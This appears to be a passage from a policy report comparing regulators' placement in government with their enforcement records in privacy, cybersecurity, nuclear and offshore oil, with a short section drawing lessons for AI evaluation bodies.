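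The number of sanctions, which does not depend on the maximum fine, rose from 106 in the commission's first year to 227 in 2025. The share of sanctions that included a fine rose from 11% to 18%. This suggests that the commission became more active, but it also had many more breaches to investigate.

The move may also have contributed to the higher maximum fine. Jo reports in *Personal Information Protection Commission Chair* that in 2021 the commission's chair, Yoon Jong-in, publicly defended the plan to raise fines as a way to bring South Korea into line with other countries. A single agency with its own head could argue for stronger powers more easily than two bodies for which privacy was a secondary duty. If the move did contribute, part of the growth in fines since 2023 is an indirect effect of it.

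In South Korea, home, mandate and powers all changed. Enforcement against public bodies followed the change of home, while the largest fines reflected the new maximum and the scale of the breaches. The next few years will be even harder to interpret, because since 11 September 2026 the commission has been able to fine a company up to 10% of its total revenue in the worst cases. Hwawoo's *기타정책동향* (2026) lists repeated intentional or grossly negligent violations within three years and harm to at least 10 million people among the triggers. The commission's proposed 2027 budget is 99.6 billion won, up 37%, according to Money Today's *Personal Information Protection Commission's budget for next year* (2026).

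The Financial Services Commission, which kept its responsibility for credit information in 2020, is one possible comparison group. If its privacy penalties grew as fast as the new commission's, the move probably had little to do with the growth.

### Brazil's three moves

Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, began work in November 2020 inside the Presidency, which supplied its budget and offices but could not overrule its decisions. The ANPD had 36 posts and borrowed all its staff from other public bodies, according to ANPD's *Relatório Anual Circunstanciado 2025* (2026). In 2022, it became an *autarquia*, a public body with its own legal identity, though it still relied on the Presidency for administrative support. A decree linked it to the Justice Ministry in January 2023, and the ministry took over that support. In September 2025, the government made it a full regulatory agency,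 and Congress confirmed this in February 2026.

| Stage | Staff | Sanction cases concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Presidency, 2020–2022 | 36 posts, all staff borrowed | None |
| Autonomous body, 2022 | Still borrowed | None |
| Linked to the Justice Ministry, 2023 to September 2025 | Still borrowed | 3 in 2023, 6 in 2024, none in 2025 |
| Full agency, from September 2025 | 213 temporary and 200 career posts, to be filled from 2026 | None by the end of 2025 |

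The authority's new rules for calculating fines explain the timing of its first sanctions at least as well as its move to the Justice Ministry does. It published the rules in February 2023, one month after the decree, and could not easily have fined anyone without them.

The numbers also do not rise as the authority becomes more independent. The average sanction case took 474 days in 2023 and 609 days in 2024, compared with a baseline of 288. In 2024, the authority finished six of its seven open cases, so it had only one of them left to conclude the next year, and it did not bring enough new cases to replace those it had finished.

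The ANPD's priorities for 2024 and 2025 included at least ten inspection activities on people's rights over their data, and it carried out 45. It did another 27 on facial recognition, eight on children's data and four on the automated collection of data from websites. Little of this work ended in a sanction, so most of it was probably guidance and prevention.

The count of sanctions also omits the ANPD's best-known action. In July 2024, while linked to the Justice Ministry, the ANPD ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train AI models and threatened a daily fine of 50,000 reais for noncompliance. It lifted the order at the end of August, after Meta agreed to tell users about the training and make it easier for them to refuse. The authority had no permanent staff and was short of money, but it may have been able to force these changes because an urgent order takes far less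 work than a full sanction case.

Staff shortages explain the ANPD's weak record better than its placement in government does. The authority attributes many of its difficulties to a lack of permanent staff, and its turnover was 27.6% in 2025. It completed neither of the two regulations it had planned for that year. It intends to speed up sanction cases in 2026 by adding staff to its enforcement unit, training them and improving its procedures.

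The new status gives the agency more protection. Directors now serve five years instead of four. The Brazilian government's *Decreto nº 12.881, de 18 de março de 2026* (2026) gives the agency financial and decision-making autonomy, although it remains linked to the Justice Ministry. But the agency must also enforce a new law on children's safety online, and *Elevation of Brazil ANPD to federal regulator brings tougher enforcement tests* (Baumert, 2026) says that agency status subjects it to closer federal oversight.

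By the end of 2025, Brazil had changed its data protection authority's home and formal independence several times but had barely changed its resources. The authority began imposing sanctions once it had rules for calculating fines, and stopped when it ran out of old cases. If sanctions rise in 2027, there will be at least three possible explanations: the authority's stronger legal position, its new staff and the new law.

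### New duties for the British regulator

Britain left its data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), independent but added to what it must consider. The Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law in June 2025, requires the ICO to take innovation and competition into account alongside its main task of protecting personal data. The ICO had also promised ministers that it would support economic growth. Its plans included cheaper training for small businesses and a "sandbox" where companies can try out new uses of data under supervision, according to Slaughter and May's *ICO updates on plans for supporting economic growth*.

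Erdos (2025), in *The UK Information Commissioner's Annual Report 2024-25*, pointed out that the Commissioner issued two fines under the UK's version of the GDPR in a year, while Germany and Spain each imposed more than 200. In November 2025, dozens of campaign groups, lawyers and academics asked a parliamentary committee to investigate what they called a "collapse in enforcement activity". In their letter, published as *Information Commissioner's Performance* (Open Rights Group, 2025), they objected most strongly to the decision not to formally investigate the Ministry of Defence over a leak that affected 19,000 Afghans seeking relocation to Britain.

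The figures run from April to March:

| | 2023/24 | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines under the UK GDPR | Fewer than 10 | 2 | 8 (£32.4 million) |
| Enforcement notices under the UK GDPR | Fewer than 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Reprimands | 31 | 9 | 7 |
| Fines for unlawful marketing | – | 9 (£0.9 million) | 10 (£1.4 million) |

The fall happened before the Act became law, so the new legal duties cannot have caused it. Political pressure for growth might have. In 2022, under the commissioner John Edwards, the regulator chose to reprimand public bodies instead of fining them in most cases, which explains part of the fall. But that policy should have produced more reprimands, and those fell too.

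Fines rose after the Act, contrary to what critics of the growth duties would predict. Two fines, on Reddit (£14.47 million) and the outsourcing company Capita (£14 million), make up 88% of the 2025/26 total. In *The ICO at a turning point*, Bishop, Llewellyn and colleagues (2026) ask whether enforcement has really picked up or several investigations simply finished in the same year. At least one of the fines had earlier origins, since the regulator had already proposed a penalty for the genetic testing company 23andMe in March 2025, according to SCL's *ICO Annual Report 2024-25*.

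The fines have also held up fairly well. In July 2026, more than half of the 2025/26 fines by value were under appeal (MLex, *UK regulator issued nearly £34m in data protection fines in 2025-2026*, 2026), but Reddit has since withdrawn its appeal and must pay in full (Wraight, *ICO's £14.47m fine on Reddit becomes final as appeal is withdrawn*, 2026).

Apart from large fines, the ICO still enforces lightly. It formally investigated 2% of the breaches reported to it in 2025/26 and closed 91% with informal advice. Complaints almost doubled to 76,743, and the share it dealt with within six months fell from 98.4% to 69.5%. Those delays are at least partly due to limited capacity, which neither a growth duty nor a new parent department would explain.

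The regulator argues that guidance and early contact with companies prevent more harm than punishment does. ICO's *Objective 1* (2026) reports that 99% of the 1,000 most visited British websites had passed its cookie checks by May 2026, after talks with their owners. For public bodies, the regulator argues that taxpayers' money should go to prevention. Both points have some merit, since a fine on a hospital takes money from patient care, and no regulator could fine a thousand websites in a year. However, the cookie figure comes from the regulator's own checks, and the talks worked partly because the owners knew that it could punish them. It sent preliminary enforcement notices to 20 websites that failed.

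The critics' evidence about results is also weak. They cite the regulator's own review, which found that reported breaches rose by an average of 11% after it adopted its policy on public bodies. But a rise in reports does not show that a regulator has stopped deterring breaches, because reports also rose by 46% in South Korea in a year of record fines.

Their most relevant complaint is that the ICO proposed to interpret its growth and innovation duty as a reason to tolerate some breaches of the consent rules in online advertising. If the regulator does this, its promotional mandate will have directly weakened enforcement. A count of fines would miss the effect, because officials would never open a case.

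### A new department for the British regulator

Responsibility for sponsoring the British data protection regulator has moved three times. It went from the Ministry of Justice to the culture department in 2015, to the new science and technology department in 2023, and to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport when the government abolished the science department in July 2026. The latest move is close to ideal for studying whether placement affects enforcement, because it came from a general reorganization after a change of prime minister rather than a dispute about privacy enforcement.

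Much else changed in the same year. The maximum fine for unlawful marketing rose in February from £500,000 to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide revenue. Edwards stepped back that month during a workplace investigation and resigned in June. On 30 September, a board-led Information Commission replaced the ICO, with the same role and powers, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

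The new department has some influence even though it cannot direct individual cases. Its secretary of state appoints the board's non-executive members, and it has inherited a decision about an independent review of the regulator's culture and governance. In July, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *Review of UK data protection regulator handed to govt's culture department* that the secretary of state was still considering how to proceed.

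So far, the treatment of public bodies looks the same. In November 2026, the regulator found that a new Home Office border system had gone live without a proper way to correct wrong information about travelers. In the first ten days, border staff sent 87 correction requests to a team that could no longer change the records, and officers wrongly detained some people for extra checks. The ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026) calls the failings significant. The regulator reprimanded the Home Office but did not fine it.

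## Cybersecurity: similar duties under different kinds of authority

Privacy regulators in the EU all have to be independent, but cybersecurity law leaves governments much freer to choose where to put their national cybersecurity agencies. Governments have put them in intelligence services, interior ministries and prime ministers' offices. In Britain, ministries enforce cybersecurity duties in some industries, while independent regulators enforce similar duties in others.

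### Five national agencies

| Agency | Home | Power over companies |
|---|---|---|
| NCSC, Britain | GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency | None |
| BSI, Germany | Interior ministry | Inspects, gives orders and can fine |
| ANSSI, France | Prime minister's defense and security secretariat | Inspects and gives orders, but others decide fines |
| ACN, Italy | Prime minister's office | Inspects, gives orders and can fine |
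| CISA, United States | Department of Homeland Security | Few; mainly advises |

All five agencies give technical advice, but their place in government does not determine their powers. The French and Italian agencies both answer to the prime minister, yet only the Italian one can fine companies itself. French law has left fines to the courts, and a 2024 government bill assigned them to a separate sanctions commission. CISA can issue binding orders to civilian federal agencies but has little authority over private companies. It also inspected high-risk chemical plants for security and could fine them until July 2023, when Congress let the law authorizing this expire.

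Politicians can remove the heads of these agencies fairly easily. President Trump dismissed CISA's first director in November 2020, after the agency contradicted claims of election fraud. Germany's interior minister removed the BSI's president in October 2022. Neither had the protection against dismissal that EU law gives the head of a privacy authority.

### Twelve British authorities

Britain's Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations took effect in May 2018. They require organizations in transport, energy, drinking water, health, digital infrastructure and some online services to protect their computer systems and report serious disruptions within 72 hours. Most EU countries assigned enforcement of the equivalent rules to one national authority, according to the UK Government's *Second Post Implementation Review of the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018*, completed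 in March 2022. Britain divided enforcement among twelve authorities because it wanted regulators who knew each industry.

These authorities can demand information, inspect, order an organization to fix a failing and impose fines of up to £17 million. Since the end of 2020, they have been able to fine without first issuing an enforcement notice. The ministry and the energy regulator, Ofgem, share responsibility for gas and electricity, but Ofgem handles enforcement, including investigations, notices and penalties, according to Ofgem (2021).

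The table shows the yearly costs that authorities gave the government's reviewers, in 2016 prices, and the number of incidents reported to those authorities in 2024. Ali and Hicks (2026) collected the incident figures for *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations* by sending freedom of information requests to each authority. GCHQ receives reports from all the authorities but is exempt from such requests.

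| Authority | Type | Yearly cost | Incidents in 2024 | Cyber incidents among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department for Transport | Ministry | £765,000 | 11 | 3 |
| Department of Health and Social Care | Ministry | £40,000 | 6 | 5 |
| Drinking Water Inspectorate | Part of the environment ministry | £195,000 | 9 | 3 |
| Scottish Government (health) | Ministry | £222,000 | 34 | 7 |
| Northern Ireland's Department of Finance | Ministry | £160,000 | 33 | 8 |
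| Energy ministry with Ofgem | Mixed | £1,410,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Civil Aviation Authority | Regulator | £266,000 | 1 | 0 |
| ICO | Regulator | £692,000 | 5 | 2 |
| Ofcom | Regulator | £91,000 | 4 | 2 |
| Drinking Water Quality Regulator for Scotland | Regulator | £51,000 | 0 | 0 |

The five ministry authorities spent an average of £276,000 a year and the four regulators £275,000, so the ministries as a group were not short of money. Spending varied far more within each group than between them. England's health department spent only £40,000, barely enough to employ one specialist. The ministry authorities also received 26 of the 30 cyber incident reports, so they had more occasions to act.

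### Did the ministries enforce less?

The authorities rarely enforced the regulations formally. By March 2022, none had imposed a penalty, and the UK Government could confirm enforcement by only two. The authorities preferred regular meetings, inspections and requests for information. They admitted that they had not taken enforcement action in some cases that warranted it. Five said they lacked the right tools, mostly because of shortages of staff and training or limits on their legal powers. Even without fines, more than 60 operators had improvement plans, which often required them to replace old systems.

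Counts of inspections and notices for each authority are hard to find. When asked for them in Parliament, James, then the digital minister, replied that the authorities held those figures (*Cybercrime*, 2019). The 2022 review still proposed collecting yearly numbers of audits and notices. Some authorities also refused to release their figures. Scottish Government officials disclosed 36 incidents since 2018 but withheld all enforcement information, arguing that the details could help an attacker (*Network and Information Systems Regulations*, 2021).

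Defra's Drinking Water Inspectorate took formal enforcement action after one incident in 2021 and another in 2022, but by April 2024 had taken none over the incidents of 2023, according to the ministry's *Request for Information* (2024). Ofcom, an independent regulator, issued no enforcement notices, penalty warnings or penalties between 2018 and April 2025, according to its *Freedom of Information request* (2025). Of the two authorities that have given clear answers, the ministry's inspectorate enforced more than the independent regulator, though this is a small comparison.

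The number of investigations would not help much. Defra (2024) explains in another letter that the inspectorate classes its response to every incident report as an investigation, so the number of investigations equals the number of reports.

Formal action is so rare that even a large difference between authorities could fail to show in the record. If an authority receives five incident reports a year and acts formally on 10% of incidents, it has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of taking no formal action in a given year. An authority that acts on 20% would still have a 33% chance (0.8⁵). Two formal actions by the water inspectorate and none by Ofcom therefore do not prove that ministries are stricter, but nothing in the British record supports the claim that ministries enforced these duties less than regulators did.

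### Differences between the sectors

Water and digital infrastructure differ in ways unrelated to who supervises them. The Drinking Water Inspectorate had supervised water companies for almost three decades before it took on cybersecurity. Its inspectors already knew the companies and were used to issuing legal orders. This suggests that having a specialist inspectorate may matter more than whether it belongs to a ministry.

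The health sector is harder to punish because England's health department funds the hospitals it supervises, so a fine would mostly move public money around. Hospitals also have less to spend on security. In the government's survey, health organizations reported investing about £109,000 a year each because of the regulations, compared with about £378,000 for water organizations. If the health department seldom enforces the rules, its closeness to the hospitals might explain why, but so might the hospitals' budgets.

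Authorities also set their own reporting thresholds under the same regulations. In England, a health incident is reportable if it causes one extra casualty or puts more than 50 patients at risk of clinical harm. For an online service, the ICO's tests include the loss of more than 750,000 user-hours. An authority that sets a high threshold will receive fewer reports and have fewer reasons to investigate. The ICO also supervises digital companies reactively, which makes enforcement less likely before something goes wrong.

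Comparing the ICO's enforcement of the NIS Regulations with its enforcement of privacy law avoids some of these problems. Linklaters' *Does a failure to enforce cyber security laws matter* reports on the firm's requests to the main sector regulators for 2021 to 2024. It found no meaningful enforcement of the NIS Regulations, but the ICO issued three fines under privacy law over the same period, totaling about £4.5 million. The ICO's placement was the same in both cases. The difference probably has much to do with the number of cases, since privacy law covers almost every organization, while the ICO (2024) had received only 37 reports under the NIS Regulations since 2020, some of which did not qualify.

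The effect of a cyberattack can determine which law applies and which regulator handles the case. Everett reports in *Fine of nearly £1m by ICO against South Staffordshire* that the ICO fined South Staffordshire Water and its parent company £963,900 after attackers published the personal data of more than 633,000 people. The ICO could impose the fine because the attackers took personal data. If they had only interrupted the water supply, the case would have gone to the water inspectorate under the NIS Regulations.

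Linklaters suspects that dividing the work among so many authorities is part of the problem. A transport or water regulator has many other urgent duties, and may lack the confidence to challenge a company on a very technical subject. This explanation applies to both ministries and independent regulators. Linklaters notes that many EU countries have also divided the work under the AI Act among many authorities, so they could end up with the same weak enforcement.

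### The bill to replace the British rules

The government has proposed strengthening the regulations while keeping the divided system. DSIT's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), an impact assessment by the former science department, lists the changes. The bill would extend the rules to more companies, raise the maximum fine, require reports of more kinds of attack and let regulators recover more of their costs from the firms they supervise. The ICO's successor would become responsible for companies that manage other organizations' computer systems, and Ofgem for firms that remotely control large amounts of electricity demand. The department and Ofcom would share responsibility for data centers. If they divided the cases, this could provide another comparison between a ministry and a regulator.

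Ministers would gain more control over all the authorities, including the independent ones. They could set common priorities, subject to Parliament's approval, and issue binding directions to a regulator or a company when national security required it. A regulator's formal independence from government would matter less in the most serious cases. These powers could make enforcement more consistent, but they would also let a minister intervene in a decision about a particular company.

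The bill passed the Commons in June 2026. According to compliancehub.wiki (2026), a compliance website, the Lords were due to begin examining it in detail on 1 September, and final approval was expected late in the year. Its main duties would not take effect until around 2028. July's reorganization of ministries also moved cybersecurity policy to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. SC Media UK's *How The UK's Recent Cabinet Changes Could Impact Cybersecurity* quotes an industry lawyer who worried that cybersecurity was neither in the new department's name nor part of its main job.

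### Enforcement under the EU's newer rules

The EU replaced its original cybersecurity directive with a much broader one, NIS2. For the most important organizations, NIS2 requires national law to set a maximum fine of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Some countries also planned to make directors personally liable for a breach or suspend them from their posts.

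Governments have again chosen different enforcers. Germany uses the BSI, in the interior ministry, and Belgium uses a cybersecurity center under the prime minister. In Italy, the ACN leads enforcement, and ministries help in their own sectors. In principle, researchers could compare these bodies much as they compare privacy authorities.

It is too early to compare how countries enforce NIS2. They had until October 2024 to put it into national law, and most missed the deadline. Germany's law took effect only in December 2025. Authorities have to identify and register thousands of organizations before they can inspect many of them, and there seems to be no equivalent yet of the EDPB's yearly table of privacy fines. Even when figures appear, differing definitions will make them hard to compare. The British reviewers decided against comparing countries under the first directive because national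 rules differed and countries counted different things as incidents.

### Should an adviser also punish?

Britain deliberately kept the NCSC out of enforcement. A company under attack may need help within hours, and it has to describe its own mistakes to get that help. If the agency helping the company could also fine it, the company's lawyers might delay the call or limit what its engineers say. The agency would then know less about the attack and have less to pass on to other possible victims.

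Some evidence supports this argument. Organizations in the regulated sectors told the NCSC informally about many more incidents than they reported to the authorities that could fine them. The government's reviewers also saw signs that fear of penalties made some organizations reluctant to report. Drawing on its experience with clients, Linklaters adds that a regulatory investigation during an attack distracts the company and discourages frank conversation. Its clients would benefit from lighter enforcement, but the problem is plausible.

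Ali and Hicks found 30 cyber incidents reported under the NIS Regulations in 2024, while the NCSC recorded 89 serious incidents in the year to August 2024. But the NCSC's figure covers the whole economy, and the regulations require a report only when an incident disrupts a service. If spies copied files from an electricity company without disrupting its service, the incident would not count. Seven of nine authorities told the reviewers that the thresholds were too high, so fear of punishment may explain only a small part of the gap in reporting.

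Their data also contain evidence against the argument. Four authorities separated the incidents that met the reporting threshold from those that did not:

| Authority | Met the threshold | Below the threshold or voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Health and Social Care | 6 | 48 |
| Drinking Water Inspectorate | 9 | 5 |
| ICO | 5 | 6 |
| Ofcom | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 21 | 62 |

Organizations sent these reports to bodies that could fine them, and three-quarters of the reports concerned incidents they did not have to report. Some organizations may have misunderstood the threshold or reported to be safe, and hospitals may see the health department more as their owner than their regulator. Still, the power to fine did not stop these organizations from reporting.

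The government's survey is consistent with this. Since the regulations took effect, 45% of responding operators had become more likely to report minor incidents voluntarily to their authority, and 42% to the NCSC. If fear of fines strongly discouraged reporting, we would expect a clearly larger increase for the NCSC, which cannot issue them. However, only 68 of 436 operators responded, and those on good terms with their regulator may have been more likely to take part. No one had yet been fined, so the survey cannot show how companies would behave under a regulator that issued fines often.

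A simple calculation shows when the argument should hold. Let b be the value of the help a company gets by reporting, p the chance that the report leads to a fine, and F the size of that fine. If reporting is voluntary and nobody would otherwise find out, the company reports only when

b > pF

A legal duty to report changes this. Let d be the chance that the authorities discover a hidden incident, and G the fine for hiding it. The company now reports when

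b + dG > pF

Suppose a company that reports an incident gets help worth £100,000 but faces a 5% chance of a £4 million fine. The expected fine is £200,000, so the company stays silent if reporting is voluntary. If hiding the incident carries a 20% chance of a £1 million fine, silence costs £200,000 on average. Reporting costs £100,000 after subtracting the value of the help, so the company reports. The calculation leaves out how much the company reveals, and a company that reports only because it must may say as little as possible.

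Governments can also limit the risk of punishment for companies that share information. A 2022 US law on reporting to CISA generally bars the government from basing enforcement on information obtained only through such a report. NIS2 provides that reporting an incident does not by itself increase a company's liability. In Britain, too, a report is not in itself grounds for a penalty. Under France's plan, ANSSI would inspect companies and a separate commission would decide on fines. Companies could therefore talk to technical staff who could not punish them, although those staff could still start a case.

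The BSI and the ACN both advise and enforce, so one agency can do both, but German companies may still tell the BSI less than British companies tell the NCSC. Privacy regulators are a better example because they depend on reports from the organizations they can fine, and they receive many. Reports to the ICO rose even as it took formal action on very few of them.

There is a good case for offering companies confidential help, but a much weaker one for never punishing them. Britain kept its main experts out of enforcement and gave enforcement powers to authorities that often lacked expertise and seldom used those powers. Linklaters suggests that the lack of enforcement may be good, since the companies are victims and already have strong reasons to avoid attacks. That argument is fair for a company with sound defenses, but an electricity company that neglects its defenses also harms its customers,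 who cannot inspect its systems.

### When a security agency wants to keep a flaw

A cybersecurity agency inside an intelligence service has a conflict of interest that an industry ministry usually does not. If the agency discovers a flaw in widely used software, it can tell the manufacturer, who will fix it, or keep quiet so that its colleagues can use the flaw to spy on an enemy. Everyone who uses the software is at risk until someone fixes the flaw.

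The US National Security Agency kept one such flaw in Microsoft Windows for its own operations. Hackers published the agency's tool for exploiting it in April 2017, and a month later the WannaCry attack used that tool to spread around the world. In Britain, WannaCry led hospitals to cancel more than 19,000 appointments and cost the health service an estimated £92 million, according to the UK Government. Microsoft had released a fix in March, so the hospitals were also to blame for not updating their computers. But they would have had longer to install the fix if the agency had reported the flaw when it found it.

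An intelligence agency can also choose to disclose flaws, as GCHQ has done. In 2019, the NCSC told Microsoft about BlueKeep, another serious Windows flaw, and the company fixed it. GCHQ has published its process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw and says that it normally starts in favour of disclosure, but the public cannot check how often it makes an exception.

Placing a cybersecurity agency outside the intelligence services can reduce this conflict without removing it. France keeps ANSSI separate from the services that carry out cyber operations, and Italy moved cybersecurity out of its intelligence department when it created the ACN in 2021. Germany's BSI is not part of an intelligence service, but its parent ministry also oversees the federal criminal police, who may want to use unfixed flaws to get into suspects' phones.

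Secrecy about enforcement is also common outside the intelligence services. Linklaters needed an order from the Information Commissioner to get even basic figures, after some authorities claimed that releasing them would endanger national security. When Ali and Hicks asked what kinds of attack had taken place, the Department for Transport and the Drinking Water Inspectorate refused to answer. Ofcom hesitated but gave the information, and so did the ICO. This is the only point on which the regulators look somewhat better than the ministries, but the sample is tiny, and the Scottish and English health authorities also answered.

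### What this means for AI evaluation bodies

Like the NCSC, Britain's AISI has technical experts but no power to make companies cooperate. The argument for separating advisers from punishment applies to it, but less strongly. The NCSC can offer urgent help to a company in trouble, while a developer can usually release its model without AISI's tests. This makes b smaller in the calculation above, so even a small risk of punishment could make a developer refuse access. There are also very few leading developers, so losing the cooperation of one would leave a large gap in what the institute knows.

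A legal duty to provide access would therefore help more than a promise never to punish. AISI could keep testing and advising, while a separate regulator enforced the duty and decided on any penalty. The two would need clear rules about what AISI tells the regulator, such as evidence that a developer had ignored a serious danger or misled the testers. Developers could still discuss ordinary technical problems in confidence. The regulator would need its own experts and enough money to take a case to court, or it could end up like the British authorities that have had the power to fine since 2018 and hardly used it.

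The argument that companies are victims is weaker for AI. A hospital does not create the ransomware that attacks it, but an AI developer builds and sells the model that may cause harm, and decides how much to test it before release. When someone steals a model or bypasses its safeguards to get help with a crime, the developer is partly a victim, and a regulator could reasonably treat that case more leniently.

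Security bodies that test AI will face a conflict like the one over software flaws. An evaluator might find a way around a model's safeguards that an intelligence service would like to use, or find that the model is unusually good at breaking into foreign networks. France's institute, which the prime minister's security secretariat helps to steer, could face this conflict, as could any institute that works closely with an intelligence agency. A government could require evaluators to report such findings to the developer by a fixed deadline, with any delay approved by someone outside the security services.

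## Safety regulators separated from industry promotion: nuclear, offshore oil and mining

Unlike most cybersecurity agencies, regulators of nuclear power, offshore oil and mining often belonged to bodies that also promoted the industry, because governments wanted more electricity, oil and coal. Japan and the United States later separated three of these regulators from those bodies.

*Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2012) gives reasons to doubt that these cases are as strong an argument against putting safety work in an industry ministry as they seem. It uses data on US federal agencies and a detailed history of the offshore regulator.

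| | Before | After | What prompted the change | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, nuclear | Agency in the economy and industry ministry | 2012: independent commission attached to the environment ministry | Fukushima, 2011 | New standards and the power to apply them to old reactors |
| US, offshore oil | One service leased, inspected and collected revenue | 2010–2011: three bodies in the Interior Department; two merged again in 2026 | Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | New well-safety rules, more money |
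| US, mining | Interior Department | 1978: Labor Department | A series of mine disasters | Stronger law, mainly for mines other than coal |

### Japan's nuclear regulator

Until 2012, Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down.

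Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, which reported in July 2012. It called the Fukushima accident man-made and concluded that the industry had captured its regulators. The regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO, had known since 2006 that a tsunami could cause a total loss of power there, but the regulators did not make TEPCO protect the plant. The commission also found that in the 1990s, officials considering whether plants should prepare for a long blackout had asked the operators to help explain why such preparation was unnecessary. That request is better evidence of capture than lenient decisions alone. But the officials who made it worked for the Nuclear Safety Commission, an advisory body outside the industry ministry, so placing regulators in that ministry cannot fully explain the capture.

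Japan's government first planned to put a new agency in the environment ministry. Parliament instead created a more independent regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which opened in September 2012. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners for five-year terms with parliament's consent. The environment ministry houses the authority but cannot direct its decisions, and the law restricts its staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. The authority can also make existing reactors meet new standards, which its predecessor could not do.

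Its record is fairly strict:

- **Restarts.** Every reactor had to pass the new standards before it could run again. By the end of 2024, 14 had restarted, out of 54 that existed before the accident. Operators closed some of the others permanently rather than pay for upgrades.
- **Refusals.** The first came in November 2024, when the authority rejected Tsuruga 2 because its owner could not rule out an active fault under the reactor.
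- **Orders.** In 2021, it barred TEPCO from moving fuel at the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant after security failures, and it kept the ban in place until December 2023. A reactor at the plant has since resumed operations, as Yamaguchi (2026), in *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws*, reports.
- **Deadlines.** In 2020, a reactor at Sendai had to shut down because its owner had missed the deadline for building an anti-terrorism facility. The authority has recently been more flexible. Ziegler (2026), in *Japan verlängert die Fristen für Anti-Terror-Anlagen in Atomkraftwerken*, reports that it extended these deadlines in August 2026, which prevented another shutdown.

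A count of refusals leaves out reactors whose owners withdraw their applications before the regulator decides. In September 2026, Chubu Electric decided to withdraw its applications to restart two reactors at Hamaoka. An independent committee had found that staff felt pressured by senior managers to manipulate earthquake data for the regulator, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026).

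It is much harder to show that the new regulator has reduced harm. Suppose a weak regulator leaves each reactor with a 1 in 2,000 chance of a severe accident per year, and a strict one cuts this to 1 in 10,000. If ten reactors run for ten years, the chance of no severe accident is 95% under the weak regulator and 99% under the strict one. A decade without an accident is therefore very weak evidence that the regulator is strict.

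Japan offers the best support for separation of the three cases, because the authority has closed a reactor over a missed deadline and refused to approve another. But its new powers and the public's fear of another Fukushima also made strict decisions easier, and an agency in the industry ministry might have become stricter under the same conditions.

### The Minerals Management Service

The US Minerals Management Service, part of the Interior Department, sold offshore drilling leases, inspected the rigs and collected the government's share of the revenue. Interior created it in 1982 because the US Geological Survey, a scientific agency, had collected oil royalties so poorly that the government was losing several hundred million dollars a year. The Survey also shared responsibility for offshore leases with another bureau, and a congressional committee complained that the two neglected some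 work, duplicated other work and fought over jurisdiction.

On 20 April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven people died, and the well spilled about 4.9 million barrels of oil. About a month later, the Interior Department announced that it would break up the Minerals Management Service because the agency's missions conflicted. A separate office took over revenue collection in October 2010. Leasing and safety stayed together until 1 October 2011, when Interior gave leasing to the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management and inspections to the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE).

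The National Academies' *Modernizing the U.S. Offshore Oil and Gas Inspection Program* (2021) gives yearly inspection figures from before and after the split. The table shows averages calculated from those figures.

| Type of inspection | Yearly average, 2009–2011 | Yearly average, 2012–2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well operations | 1,004 | 1,509 | +50% |
| Production platforms | 4,119 | 3,473 | −16% |
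| Environmental | 3,767 | 3,029 | −20% |
| Pipelines | 92 | 4,073 | About 44 times as many |
| Meters | 6,450 | 5,018 | −22% |
| Other | 584 | 1,277 | +119% |

The split may have contributed to the rise in well inspections, although that rise had already begun in 2011. It probably does not explain the jump in pipeline inspections from 214 in 2014 to 5,277 in 2015. A change that sudden could reflect new priorities or a new way of counting.

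Platform inspections fell partly because there were fewer platforms. Each inspection may also have become more thorough. Interior planned to send teams instead of single inspectors. It also required inspectors to watch tests of blowout preventers, which seal a well in an emergency, and this could keep them on one rig for days. Spending on inspectors' labor in the Gulf rose from $6.8 million in 2012 to $13.2 million in 2019.

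Meter inspections check the equipment that determines royalty payments and have little to do with safety. They made up 40% of all inspections in 2009. If revenue collection had been crowding out safety work, that share should have fallen after a separate office took over collection. Excluding pipelines, it fell modestly, to 34% by 2019.

### Violations and penalties

The old service found many violations but seldom fined anyone. GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2012) counted about 34,700 violations on rigs and platforms in the Gulf from 2000 to September 2011. Fewer than 3% led to a civil penalty, and the penalties totaled about $18 million. Shutdown orders were a more serious threat. About half of platform violations led to one, either for a piece of equipment or, occasionally, for the whole platform.

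District managers rejected 44% of the 1,439 violations that inspectors recommended for a penalty review. These figures do not show which companies benefited. If influential companies benefited most, that would be good evidence of regulatory capture.

The service also nearly stopped making unannounced visits, which fell from about 11% of platform inspections in 2000 to about 1% in 2008 and 2009. Inspectors found violations on 45% of unannounced visits to platforms and 28% of announced ones, though they may have saved surprise visits for companies they already suspected. After the split, Interior told each Gulf district to make surprise visits to 15% of its staffed platforms and rigs in fiscal 2012.

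The figures for violations after the split are less reliable. GAO's totals work out to 0.94 violations per platform inspection in 2000 and 0.83 in 2010. Bud's Offshore Energy (2026), an industry blog, gives a Gulf average of 0.57 for 2023. Platforms may have become safer, inspectors may have become more lenient, or the two sources may count inspections differently.

Fines seem to have remained rare. Smith (2013), in *Analyzing BSEE violation patterns*, calculated that companies had paid about $25.9 million in 532 penalty cases since 1997, or roughly $49,000 a case. The maximum fine rose only from $40,000 per violation per day before the split to $45,463 in 2020. GAO's *Offshore Oil and Gas* later found that BSEE's citations for failing to remove old wells and platforms on time amounted to warnings, and that the bureau rarely imposed fines, which could take years.

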